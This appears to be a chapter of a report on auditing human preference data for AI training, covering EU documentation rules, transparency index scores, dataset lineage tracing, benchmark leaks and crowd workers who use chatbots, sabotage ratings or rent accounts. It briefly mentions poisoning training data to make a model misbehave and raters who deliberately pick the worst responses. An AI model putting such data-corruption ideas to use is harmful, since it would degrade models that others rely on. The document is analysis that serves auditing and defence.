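Signatories also have to update the documentation when something relevant changes, and keep earlier versions until ten years after the model went on the market. If a developer replaces a version nine years after release, it has to keep the old one for only one more year. Old versions would help an auditor check whether an account has changed. If the fictional developer reported 400 experts in one version and 300 in the next, the auditor could ask about the other 100.

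Under Measure 1.3, signatories must check the quality and integrity of the documented information, keep it as evidence of compliance and protect it from "unintended alterations". The measure encourages them to follow established technical standards but doesn't prescribe a method. A developer who deliberately rewrote an old version would break the promise to keep it, but an outsider might never notice unless someone else held a copy or hash of the original.

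The three measures and the Form don't require item-level records. The duties to retain and protect information apply to the documentation, so a developer could apparently delete its comparisons and keep the 300 words. The AI Office can request additional information if its work requires it, which might include the comparisons, but it can't obtain worker identifiers or critiques that nobody saved.

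The AI Act also requires developers to publish a separate summary of their training content, using a template from the AI Office, whether or not they have signed the Code. Wan and colleagues expect this requirement to improve disclosure about training data, and they matched their own data categories to the template. The Form's tick-boxes use the template's definitions, so the public summary may show what kinds of data a company used better than it shows how a worker made a judgment.

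### What 13 companies disclose

The EU's rules lead mostly to private documentation. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures what companies disclose publicly. Its 2025 edition scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, and the average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each.

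Three indicators concern people who make or label data, and each applies to a company's five largest sources of new human-generated data:

- **New human-generated data sources:** what the sources are.
- **Instructions for data generation:** what instructions the developer gives.
- **Data laborer practices:** how the workers are paid, where they are and what labour protections they have.

Wan and colleagues' published table of data-acquisition scores groups these three indicators with nine others. Each company's total still limits how many of the three points it could have earned. AI21 Labs, for example, earned 11 of the 12 points, so it missed at most one of the three.

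| Company | Data-acquisition points, out of 12 | Possible points on the three human-data indicators |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12 | 3 |
| AI21 Labs | 11 | 2 or 3 |
| Writer | 7 | 0 to 3 |
| Google | 4 | 0 to 3 |
| Meta | 4 | 0 to 2 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 0 to 3 |
| Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek | 2 each | 0 to 2 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0 | 0 |

Meta's upper limit is lower than Google's because, according to Wan and colleagues, Meta no longer discloses its instructions for creating data. At least eight of the 13 companies therefore missed one or more of the three points, and only IBM certainly earned all three.

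Another indicator, closer to what an auditor needs, is whether a third party has direct access to the data used to build the model. IBM earned this point and Writer may have, but no other company did. Eight companies scored zero on all five indicators in that group, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta earned only the point for disclosing the size of their data.

Signing the EU's Code doesn't guarantee public disclosure about data. Mistral signed the full Code but scored zero on all 34 indicators about how it builds its models. AI21 Labs came third overall in the Index without signing. Signatories scored 11.2 points higher on average, mostly because they disclosed more about how people use their models. The Code and the Index are not entirely independent, since Rishi Bommasani, who leads the Index, was one of the Code's authors.

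### What a point proves

A company can earn a disclosure point either by describing its data workers or by having none to describe. In the *AI21 Transparency Report*, published by Stanford CRFM, which runs the Index, AI21 Labs lists public data, licensed data, model-generated data and data from its own products. Its answer doesn't mention having people create or annotate data, although the indicator lists this as a possible method. The company may therefore have earned its points on human data because it used none.

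In the previous edition, too, several companies earned points by clarifying that they used no human labour. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025) still listed data labour among the areas where most developers remained opaque.

On several indicators, Wan and colleagues now also award the point to a developer that says it doesn't have the information, provided that it names the party that does. If a contract forbids disclosure, a developer can generally earn the point by being clear about the contract. Their example is a developer that needs energy figures from a cloud provider, but one that buys comparisons from a vendor could be in the same position. Naming the vendor would show an auditor whom to ask next, although it would provide no information about the workers.

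A missing point is also ambiguous, because it could reflect a company's unwillingness to prepare a report as well as a lack of anything to put in it. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the 2025 Index, and the research team wrote the other six from public material. For 59% of the indicators about how companies build their models, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024.

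NVIDIA was one of the companies that declined, and the Index doesn't score it. Yet it published HelpSteer3 with the names of its vendors, the number of workers and the rules for dropping judgments. An outsider can learn more about the comparisons in HelpSteer3 than about the feedback used to train most models in the Index.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the two scores are hard to compare. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, the researchers made several of the others stricter, and the set of companies changed. Still, the new test probably doesn't explain the whole decline, because Wan and colleagues also found companies withholding specific facts that they used to publish, such as Meta's instructions. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta didn't release a technical report for Llama 4, and Google published its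 Gemini 2.5 report late.

The scores don't measure whether a disclosure is true. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time, and the companies could dispute the results. The scores therefore probably reflect what the companies disclosed, but the researchers didn't inspect training data or interview workers. The fictional developer could earn all three human-data points by naming its vendor, publishing its instructions and describing the experts' pay, locations and protections, even if 100 of the experts had lent their accounts to somebody else. A company with no points could also have excellent internal records.

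### The decline in published detail

The Index covers topics from energy use to whistleblower policies, so it has only a little space for feedback. Chalkidis looks only at feedback, surveying the public documentation of six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The documents run from the 2022 InstructGPT paper to the August 2025 report on GPT-5.

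Chalkidis asked ten questions about each family:

1. What objectives should the model meet?
2. Who chose them?
3. Which takes priority when they conflict?
4. How did workers make their judgments?
5. How did the developer hire and prepare the workers?
6. How did it select the prompts?
7. Did it filter the judgments?
8. How many did it collect?
9. How did it use them in training?
10. Did it publish them?

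Chalkidis graded the answers from 0 to 4, where 0 means no information, 1 or 2 means limited and vague information, 3 means nearly complete information, and 4 means information that meets the standards of open science. Only GPT, Claude and Llama had high-quality information even in their early versions, and for all three the detail later declined sharply or disappeared.

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper described how contractors were screened, reported their age, gender and education, and linked to their instructions. For GPT-4, OpenAI said it had collected more comparisons and mixed in some synthetic ones, but did not say who made them. Anthropic's 2022 paper gave similar details about its workers, and the company released about 160,000 comparisons. For Claude 3, Anthropic said only that it worked with several data-work platforms, whose workers' tasks included selecting preferred outputs. Meta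 reported collecting about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, but did not report how many people made them. The model card for Llama 4 refers to "human-generated data from our vendors" combined with synthetic data.

Filtering is one of the weakest areas of disclosure. Chalkidis found no information about it for Gemini, Gemma or Qwen. For Llama 3, Meta described removing examples with too many emojis or an overly apologetic tone, but Chalkidis couldn't tell whether this applied to the comparisons or only to the example answers that Meta also used in training. Anthropic was much clearer in its 2022 paper, where it reported dropping every comparison in which the worker chose the weakest available strength of preference. That explanation took one sentence, so lack of space is a poor reason to omit a filtering rule.

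Even detailed papers can be unclear about who made the judgments. Chalkidis takes the InstructGPT paper to mean that OpenAI's contractors compared responses to about 10,000 prompts and its customers compared responses to about 41,000, and wonders how untrained customers could have done this. More likely, the contractors wrote the first group of prompts and the customers wrote the second, since customers submitted prompts through OpenAI's website and contractors ranked the responses. Recording the prompt's author and the person who ranked the responses in separate fields would avoid this confusion.

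Chalkidis assigned all the survey's grades alone, and another reader might have given some documents a 2 instead of a 3. The survey also leaves out DeepSeek and Mistral. But Chalkidis quotes the documents at length, and the difference between how the InstructGPT and GPT-4 documents describe their workers is too large to depend on one reader's judgment.

### AI assistance falls between the categories

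The Form, the Index and Chalkidis's survey cover most of the five parts of a claim about feedback, but each has the same gap.

| Part of the claim | Model Documentation Form | Transparency Index | Chalkidis's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged | Annotation resources | Sources, pay, location and protections | Hiring, selection and training |
| Protocol | Annotation methods | Instructions | Design of the task and priorities |
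| Assistance | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Judgments kept | General account of curation | Methods of data processing | Filtering and volume |
| Model trained | Training stages | Training stages and objectives | Use of the judgments in training |

All three treat synthetic data as separate from people's work, but a comparison that an expert makes after reading a model's critique doesn't fit clearly into either category. The fictional developer could truthfully list its experts as a source of human data and its critic model as a source of synthetic data without revealing that the experts had read the critiques before choosing.

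A careful developer would mention assistance under "annotation methods", but a developer can fill in every field without mentioning it. The next version of the Form could add a question about which model outputs and tools workers saw while judging. The answer would take up little of the 300 words and would matter more to an auditor than another sentence about the vendor's recruitment.

### Why developers stay silent

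Trade secrecy is the most common reason companies give for withholding information. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic described information on 27 of the 100 indicators as proprietary and said it withheld this information "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Amazon acknowledged that it did not publicly disclose information on 33 indicators, and Google acknowledged the same for 30.

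Google also gave more specific reasons. It said that details of its training data and how it acquired that data could help attackers poison it by adding examples designed to make a model misbehave. It also worried that competitors or attackers could combine several harmless-looking facts about computing power and model design to work out how it builds its models. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits make it risky to be open about training data, a reason companies have less incentive to advertise.

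These concerns apply to some facts about feedback more than to others. A labelling guide may contain years of decisions about how a model should handle difficult requests, and a competitor could copy it. An attacker who knew the vendor's name and its entrance test might try to get hired. But it's hard to see what a competitor or an attacker would gain from learning that 300 experts made the comparisons instead of 400, or that they read a critique first. Copyright lawsuits also seem less relevant to comparisons a company paid people to make than to books or articles it took from the web.

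Wan and colleagues reply that companies in similar circumstances make very different choices about disclosure. IBM disclosed enough to earn every point on how it builds its models, including those on data, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell to other businesses, although one company that declined to take part said this kind of transparency was unsuitable for companies that do. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers may want more information because they take on some of the risk when they build a product on a model.

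IBM has disclosed this much and stayed in business, but other companies might lose more by doing the same. IBM estimated the total cost of one of its Granite models at $10 million. A company trying to build the most capable model in the world probably has more secrets worth copying, and the large developers in the Index tend to be more guarded than the smaller ones about how they build their models.

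The security argument has a similar weakness. Wan and colleagues point out that Anthropic and Google cite security to justify withholding some information, yet both publish enough about how they protect their models from theft to earn the scoring point for it. Companies can evidently describe sensitive matters in general terms. A developer could do the same for feedback by publishing how many people took part, what assistance they had and how the filter worked, while keeping the full labelling guide private.

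Chalkidis doubts that secrecy is the main cause of the decline. Developers' reports now focus on reasoning, images and tool use, and there may be little new to say about collecting comparisons. Models also generate much more of the training data than they used to. Chalkidis couldn't tell from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic documents whether or how the companies used human judgments in training. If human feedback has become a small part of the process, a short account would be reasonable, but developers would still need to tell readers that its role is small.

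Chalkidis also objects to the silence for the workers' sake. If a report describes a model's abilities at length but leaves out the people who judged its answers, readers are likely to underestimate how much the model depends on them. The Dutch research organisation SOMO finds that AI companies rarely disclose whether they do this work in-house or through intermediaries. This makes an audit harder, because the auditor doesn't know whether the developer or a vendor holds the records.

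Most arguments for secrecy are arguments against publishing information, and they are much weaker against showing it to a regulator that has to keep it confidential or an auditor who agrees to. The EU's Code already relies on this distinction, since a developer can withhold its annotation methods from the public but still has to describe them to the AI Office. Confidentiality is also no reason to avoid keeping item-level records, because a developer can keep them without publishing them.

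## Reconstructing where published datasets came from

A developer can keep its own feedback records confidential, but it may also train on public datasets, whose origins anyone can try to trace. Public datasets often reuse rows from older ones, which may themselves contain reused rows, so a comparison might have originated with a person or a model several datasets earlier. An auditor can look for the origin by reading what the datasets' makers wrote about them or by searching older datasets for the same text.

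### Building a family tree from documents

Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, automated the reading. Their system draws a graph in which each node is a dataset and each link connects a dataset to one that its makers drew on. They started from 83 popular datasets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models and data. Nearly all of these contain questions and example answers instead of comparisons. For each dataset, the system works as follows:

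1. It confirms that the dataset exists on Hugging Face and takes the earlier of the upload date and the paper's date as the release date.
2. A language model reads the dataset's page and finds links to papers, code repositories and blogs. Other models fetch these and strip out formatting and code.
3. Several models list the datasets that the makers used, leaving out any that the makers mention only as a test or a comparison. Each entry gives the source, the kind of relation, a confidence score and the supporting evidence.
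4. Another model merges the entries and matches informal names to exact Hugging Face identifiers. "NuminaMath", for example, could mean NuminaMath-CoT or NuminaMath-1.5. The model deletes links to sources newer than the dataset, and low-confidence links that lack evidence.
5. People review the remaining links with low confidence.
6. The sources join the queue, and the system repeats the process for each one until it reaches datasets with no identifiable parents or from before 2020.

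The finished graph has 430 datasets and 971 links. Li and colleagues used it to look for datasets that included the same source twice. The worst case was open-instruct-v1, which included the self_instruct dataset directly and, according to the graph, again through Stanford's Alpaca. Li and colleagues then compared the rows and found a redundancy rate of 46.48%, counting only exact copies. If the same share of 200,000 comparisons were repeats, only about 107,000 would be distinct.

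The graph also helped them find training data that contained test questions. Omni-MATH is a benchmark of 4,406 olympiad-level maths problems, and 1,672 of them (37.95%) were in the training dataset Caco-1.3M. Caco's makers had included the benchmark only indirectly, by using two other datasets that contained it, DeepScaleR and Big-Math. If each problem appears once, the 1,672 make up about 0.13% of Caco's 1.3 million rows, so someone who read 300 random rows would miss all of them about two times in three.

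Seven of Caco's eight authors also worked on *Tracing the Roots*. Apparently, even people who build a dataset can overlook what it inherited, so their sincere statement about its sources isn't conclusive.

A link in the graph doesn't prove that particular rows were copied. For example, the graph has a path from the benchmark TheoremQA to a dataset called DeepMath-103K, but Li and colleagues list no measured leak for DeepMath-103K. The Caco finding is stronger because they also checked the rows.

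### How accurate is the graph?

Li and colleagues don't report how many of the 971 links are correct, or how many real links the system missed. They could have estimated both by tracing a random sample of datasets by hand. People reviewed only the low-confidence links, so errors among the rest could have remained.

Some rules also make particular errors likely. If a dataset's makers write only that it is "based on" another, the system infers the relation from context or defaults to "direct inclusion", the strongest claim, which means that the makers copied rows unchanged. The system can therefore record copying that the description doesn't establish.

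The published results appear to contain errors and omissions. Li and colleagues date FineWeb, a huge collection of web text, to September 2021, but Hugging Face released it in 2024. The error matters because the system uses dates to delete impossible links. Li and colleagues also count 212 datasets as having no parents, including "openr1_hard" and "GPT4-LLM-Cleaned", whose names suggest that somebody selected or cleaned rows from an older dataset.

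Another rough check comes from an earlier version of the system, which the same Shanghai laboratory described in *OpenDataArena* (2025), four months before *Tracing the Roots*. In the table, depth is the average number of generations behind a dataset.

| | *OpenDataArena*, December 2025 | Li and colleagues, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting datasets | 70 | 83 |
| Datasets in the graph | 411 | 430 |
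| Links | 941 | 971 |
| Depth, maths | 5.18 | 2.92 |
| Depth, code | 4.15 | 2.12 |
| Depth, science | 3.71 | 2.82 |
| Depth, general | 4.83 | 1.05 |

The totals are similar, but the depths differ. In December, science had the shallowest ancestry and general-purpose data the second deepest. By April, general-purpose data was the shallowest by far. The difference is probably mostly due to how the datasets were counted. The earlier analysis seems to include every ancestor of a domain's starting datasets, whatever its subject, while the later one sorts all 430 datasets by subject first. For auditing a particular dataset, the individual links are more useful than either set of averages, because an auditor can check them against the underlying documents.

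### UltraFeedback and its descendants

Preference data is harder to trace than maths problems because somebody can copy a pair of responses and change which one is marked as preferred. UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset labelled by GPT-4, is an example of how much a dataset can change between versions.

GPT-4 scored four responses to each prompt on several qualities and gave each an overall score. In the first release, some poor responses had an overall score of 10 instead of 1. The makers later corrected the scores, but other people had already turned the dataset into pairs, a step called binarising. Hugging Face's version took the response with the highest overall score as the winner and picked one of the other three at random as the loser.

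Suppose the correct scores for four responses are 1, 7, 6 and 5. If the 1 becomes a 10, the worst response is labeled the winner, and a reward model trained on that response paired with a loser learns to prefer it. Anyone who later copies only the prompt, the winner and the loser also copies the mistake, without the scores that might have revealed it.

Argilla, a company that makes annotation software, noticed the problem and published its own binarised version of UltraFeedback, which ranked responses by their average score on the individual qualities instead. It later released a cleaned version without the prompts from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Li and colleagues found 811 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions in UltraFeedback.

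A developer who reports training on "UltraFeedback" could therefore mean any of several datasets with different prompts and preferred responses. An auditor needs the exact version, preferably with a hash of the file.

UltraFeedback, which contains GPT-4's ratings, is still in use. In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained 60 reward models on 99,926 pairs from sources that included UltraFeedback and NVIDIA's human-rated HelpSteer. If this mixture of GPT-4's and people's judgments appeared under a new name, a reader could easily mistake all of it for human feedback.

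### Skywork's preference mixture

The Chinese company Skywork AI built its preference mixture from several older datasets. The first version had about 80,000 pairs. Some came from NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, in which people judged the responses, and others from OffsetBias, WildGuardMix and the Magpie collections, which rely heavily on model-generated text and labels. A reader can't tell from the name "Skywork" which judgments came from people.

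Some of the prompts also overlapped with RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Skywork removed the overlapping pairs it had found and released the rest as version 0.2. A reward model trained on version 0.1 might therefore do better on RewardBench than on unfamiliar prompts. Without the version number, an auditor can't tell whether to be suspicious of a high score.

Similar names can also cause mistakes. Skywork also published Skywork-OR1-RL-Data, a dataset of problems with checkable answers, and Li and colleagues found 96.80% of Omni-MATH in it. That leak is serious, but it involves a different dataset and a different benchmark. A person or program that matched the two datasets by company name would wrongly attribute the leak to the preference mixture.

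### Checking the labels with another model

An auditor can know which datasets a dataset was built from and still not know whether its labels make sense. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked the labels in five public preference datasets: UltraFeedback, HelpSteer, Code-Preference-Pairs, and two general-purpose mixtures, TuluDPO and ORPO. They scored both responses in every pair with a reward model called FsfairX, then counted how often the recorded winner scored higher.

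In four of the five datasets, FsfairX agreed with the recorded choice for only 70–80% of pairs. It agreed more often in Code-Preference-Pairs, perhaps because a syntax error or a missing feature makes the worse answer easier to spot. A brief comparison with a second reward model led to similar conclusions.

The other 20–30% of labels aren't necessarily wrong. FsfairX agreed with the labels about as often as InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other. In HelpSteer, the two responses often had nearly the same score, and disagreement over such pairs means little. FsfairX also may not have been fully independent of the labels, since its developers had trained it on a mixture of preference datasets. If that mixture contained any of the same pairs, the agreement rate would be too high.

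Djuhera and colleagues then used the scores to build a new dataset, UltraMix, with 190,000 pairs from all five sources. For nearly all of the pairs, they required the recorded winner to have the higher FsfairX score. They also removed duplicates, because TuluDPO overlapped substantially with UltraFeedback. The filtering seems to have worked for training, since all eight models they tested had a higher average score after training on UltraMix than on TuluDPO, even though UltraMix is 30% smaller.

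For an auditor, though, this is close to the filter that raised suspicion in the fictional developer's claim, because a person's choice from HelpSteer usually survives in UltraMix only if a model agrees with it. Unlike the fictional developer, who has published no rule or scores, Djuhera and colleagues published the rule and the scores for all five original datasets, so anyone can count the human choices that the filter removed.

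An early version of UltraMix improved on TuluDPO mostly through a higher TruthfulQA score, which rose from 56.78% to 61.45% for a model based on Llama. Part of that gain could be a leak if Djuhera and colleagues used a copy of UltraFeedback that still contained the TruthfulQA questions. A leak is unlikely to be the main reason, though, because training on UltraFeedback alone raised the same model's score from 46.84% to only 50.26%, while training on Code-Preference-Pairs, which contains only programming tasks, raised it to 56.15%. Somebody could settle the question by removing the TruthfulQA prompts and training again.

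### Searching for the same text

The family tree of datasets in *Tracing the Roots* depends on documents. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't find a source that a dataset's makers forgot to mention or chose to hide. An auditor who has both the dataset and the source can sometimes detect the connection by comparing their contents.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, traced maths problems with checkable answers to their earliest known sources. They put every problem into a standard format, hashed it, and went through the datasets in order of release to find the first one containing each hash. To catch reworded copies, they also used a language model to find problems with similar meanings and checked the proposed matches by hand. If at least 1% of the problems still had no match, they looked for datasets they might have missed and started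 again.

Researchers matched more than 99.7% of about 1.45 million problems to 20 sources. Later datasets had reused a sizeable share of the problems from some of these sources without explicit credit. The documentation alone would not have revealed this reuse.

The earliest known source may not be the original one. Huang and colleagues' 20 sources include problems that they could trace only as far as DAPO and AReaL-boba, which are themselves training datasets. Some of those problems may come from a website or textbook that nobody has matched yet. Heavy rewriting can also hide a match, and then a sentence in a paper may be the only clue to the source, so it is best to use both text matching and the papers' own descriptions.

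An auditor could adapt the text search to comparisons by hashing the prompt and both responses, in a fixed order, and storing the winner separately. If the hash also appears in UltraFeedback with the same winner, the label probably came from GPT-4. If the winner is different, somebody probably relabelled the pair or corrected a score, and the auditor can ask about that row.

### What nobody can recover

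Basic facts about a dataset can be lost for good. Zewe explains in *Transparency is often lacking in datasets used to train large language models* that information about origins and permitted uses often disappears or gets confused when people combine collections. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit public datasets, tried to fill in missing licences. According to MIT Sloan, the group reduced the share of datasets with an unspecified licence to 30%. The makers of those remaining datasets could have recorded the licence in one line. The group's free online tool lets other people filter datasets by licence and look up their history.

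Facts about individual judgments are even harder to recover. Reconstruction can identify HelpSteer2 in a mixture, but it can't recover the worker identifiers that NVIDIA left out of the release.

Reconstruction cannot trace private data. For the reward model behind Nemotron 3 Super, it can trace the public sources but not the newer preference data that NVIDIA added to them. It also cannot trace the fictional developer's 200,000 comparisons, because they came straight from a vendor and there is no older public dataset to match them against. An auditor would not have to guess if the developer made a manifest, a signed list of inputs, when it assembled the data.

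## Reports and experiments on who produces the labels

A manifest would show an auditor which file the vendor delivered, and item-level records might link every row to a worker, but that worker may not have made the judgment. They could have copied it from a chatbot, rented their account to somebody else or clicked without reading. Nobody knows exactly how often this happens, partly because the people who do it have good reason to hide it.

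### Contractors fired for using AI

In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that companies supplying contractors to OpenAI had fired several of them for using AI. The article, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), drew on internal documents and interviews with three contractors. According to one document, the projects can include more than ten thousand people. Two of the contractors said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor admitted using it and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

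The contractors' work includes the kind of feedback used to train reward models. A week earlier, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) had reported that people were reading ChatGPT users' conversations to improve OpenAI's models. Hundreds of contractors on that project rate and critique ChatGPT's responses, for example by checking that they aren't too sycophantic.

Other contractors review this work for signs of AI, but their instructions forbid them to use GPTZero or any other AI detector because "They are not reliable." Instead, they judge the overall pattern of repeated words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. They have to keep their reasons secret, since a contractor who knew the signs could avoid them. This secrecy also prevents accused contractors from answering the evidence, so some of the people fired may have been innocent.

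Mercor, a vendor that two of the contractors worked for, told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI. OpenAI declined to comment, according to the excerpts in Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026). Mercor's statement covers the contractor's removal but not the work they have already submitted, so an auditor should ask whether the vendor withdraws that work too.

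The interviews and documents are good evidence that some contractors break the ban and that vendors act when they catch them, but they don't reliably show how many contractors break it. One contractor told Cox that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". In a group of 10,000, "tons" could mean 50 people (0.5%) or 500 (5%), and neither figure would include those who weren't caught. Contractors who agree to talk to a reporter may also have seen more misconduct than their colleagues.

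A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one. They doubted that this made much difference because hundreds of other people were also rating responses.

Whether a lone saboteur makes a difference depends partly on the protocol. HelpSteer3's rule for dropping outlying scores would often have cancelled out a lone saboteur's scores. The fictional developer collected only one judgment per task, so nobody could outvote a saboteur. One expert who always picked the worse response would add 500 reversed comparisons to the dataset, and one who chose at random would add about 250.

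### Measuring AI use among crowd workers

The best-known estimate of AI use by crowd workers dates from June 2023. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, $1 for each medical paper abstract they summarised. Each summary was expected to take about four minutes. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 46 summaries.

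Veselovsky and colleagues found that ready-made detectors did badly on this kind of text. GPTZero recognised only six of ten summaries they had generated with ChatGPT. They therefore trained their own classifier, using human summaries from an earlier study and 320 summaries they generated with ChatGPT. It classified about 99% of test examples correctly.

The classifier rated 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as more likely than not to be AI-written, and 15 (33%) as at least 98% likely to be. The often-quoted range of 33–46% therefore comes from applying a strict and a lenient threshold to the same summaries. With only 46 summaries, the statistical uncertainty is wider, and the 95% confidence intervals together run from 20% to 61%.

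The researchers also logged keystrokes to check the classifier. Workers typed five of the summaries without pasting anything. The classifier labelled all five as human, but five summaries are too few to show that it rarely mislabels human writing.

*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* reports a follow-up study run four to six weeks later on Prolific, a platform for researchers. Using a similar task and classifier, the researchers estimated that about a third of 161 workers had used a language model. They then randomly divided another 720 workers into nine groups to test ways of preventing this. Without restrictions, an estimated 27.6% used a language model. When the researchers directly asked workers not to, and showed them the abstract as an image so that they couldn't copy the text, the estimate fell to 15.9%. A vaguer request to summarise the abstract "in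 your own words" had no clear effect.

A contract like Mercor's might deter more people than a request does, because contractors can lose their jobs, but the experiment suggests that some would still ignore it.

More recent evidence comes mostly from surveys. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI-generated ones. Because this figure counts researchers who noticed any AI use, the share of workers who used AI could be very different. Researchers with more than five years' experience noticed it more often (60%), which suggests that less experienced researchers missed some cases. Six of the 44 had left such answers in their data without any special treatment. Velutharambath and colleagues also cite a 2025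 study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions.

All these figures are for writing tasks. A worker comparing two responses records the choice with a click, so a chatbot saves no typing, but it does save the worker from reading two long answers. The rate of chatbot use for comparisons could therefore be higher or lower than a third. A rate from an open crowdsourcing platform also may not apply to a vendor that interviews its workers and monitors them more closely.

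### What a detector's flag is worth

If workers justify their choices in writing, as the fictional experts did, a vendor could run the justifications through a detector. Suppose the detector catches 80% of the experts who used AI and wrongly flags 5% of those who didn't. If 40 of the 400 experts used AI, it correctly flags 32 of them. It also flags 18 of the 360 honest experts, so only 32 of the 50 flags, or 64%, are right. The figure depends heavily on how common AI use is:

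| Experts who used AI | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (5%) | 16 | 19 | 46% |
| 40 (10%) | 32 | 18 | 64% |
| 120 (30%) | 96 | 14 | 87% |

In the middle case, a vendor that fired every flagged expert would lose 18 honest ones and keep eight who had used AI. The OpenAI contractors' rule, "Judge the overall pattern, not one clue", is therefore sensible, although people's error rates may be no lower than a detector's.

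The same detector can be more useful for estimating the overall rate. In the middle case, it flags 12.5% of the experts. Subtracting the 5% false-positive rate leaves 7.5%, and dividing by 0.75 (the 80% detection rate minus the 5% false-positive rate) gives the true rate, 10%. The Prolific study used a similar correction for one of its estimates. An auditor could do the same and report that about 40 experts had probably used AI, without claiming to know which ones.

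The correction works only if the error rates are right for the workers and AI models being studied. Veselovsky and colleagues report that a classifier OpenAI once offered recognised only 26% of AI-written texts. A detector trained on one model's style may also miss text from a newer model or text that a worker has edited. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that it is not yet feasible to reliably separate human from AI-assisted answers in crowdsourced writing.

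### Detecting copied choices

When workers submit only a choice between responses, with no written justification, there is no text to check for signs of LLM use. Screening out workers whose choices differ from everyone else's can favour workers who cheat. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, studied MultiPref, which has judgments from both experts and ordinary workers. They found that GPT-4's choices were more closely related to people's choices than two experts' choices were to each other, so a worker who copied GPT-4 could look unusually good.

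Zhang and colleagues instead measure whether a worker agrees with colleagues for reasons that GPT-4's answer doesn't explain. In simplified form, the method works as follows:

1. Ask GPT-4 to judge every pair, and group together the pairs on which it gave the same answer.
2. Within a group, measure how often the worker and a colleague agree about the same pair.
3. Measure how often the worker's choice on one pair matches the colleague's choice on a different pair.
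4. Subtract the second rate from the first.

Suppose that GPT-4 prefers response A for every pair in a group, while careful workers choose A for 70% of the pairs. A worker who copies GPT-4 always chooses A, and so agrees with a careful colleague 70% of the time. That rate is the same when their answers come from different pairs, so the score, which is the difference between the two rates, is zero. Two careful workers might agree on only 66% of the same pairs, but they would match just 58% of the time across different pairs (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so their score is 8 points. The worker who copies GPT-4 therefore gets a lower score despite agreeing with careful colleagues more often.

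To test the method, the researchers replaced up to a fifth of MultiPref's workers with simulated ones who copied GPT-4, and added others who answered randomly or nearly always gave the most common answer. The score ranked an original worker above a simulated one 85% of the time on average, compared with 65% for simple agreement and 68–70% for three other methods.

These simulated cheats were easy to catch because they copied GPT-4 on every pair and the researchers used GPT-4 to check them. A real worker might ask a different chatbot, or ask only about the hard pairs. The method also needs several judgments of each pair, so it wouldn't work on the fictional developer's dataset unless an auditor paid other experts to judge a sample again. The experiment doesn't show how many real workers copy their choices, because it measured how well the method finds simulated cheats.

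Asking workers whether they used a language model is easier but unreliable. In the Prolific experiment, strict checks identified 31 workers who had almost certainly used one, and only 11 admitted it.

Honest workers can also be wrong about what they chose. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the rejected response and described it as the chosen one. People did not object to 91% of these 200 swaps, and some explained at length why the response they had rejected was better. If an auditor showed the fictional cardiologist comparison 81442 with the winner reversed, the cardiologist might well defend the reversed choice. A worker's later confirmation is therefore poor evidence that a record is accurate.

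### Rented and shared accounts

The person using an account may not be the person who passed the vendor's checks. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes an undercover investigation into the trade in accounts for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. An Outlier worker quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* described the job as comparing two models' answers to the same prompt, so traded accounts can be used to make these comparisons.

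The trade in Outlier accounts exists because Outlier pays workers in rich countries more. Someone with a European or American identity opens an account and lets a worker in a poorer country use it, and the two split the pay. The worker connects through a residential proxy, a service that makes internet traffic appear to come from a home in the right country.

One reporter posed as a Spanish resident and met a man with a Kenyan phone number who wanted to open an Outlier account in the reporter's name. The man started the registration through a Spanish proxy, and Outlier sent its confirmation message to the reporter's phone. The reporter stopped when the system asked for photo ID. Another reporter advertised for workers, offering 40% of an account's earnings. One applicant replied that a Canadian account owner was already paying him 50%. Another applicant said he managed a team of workers and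 that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

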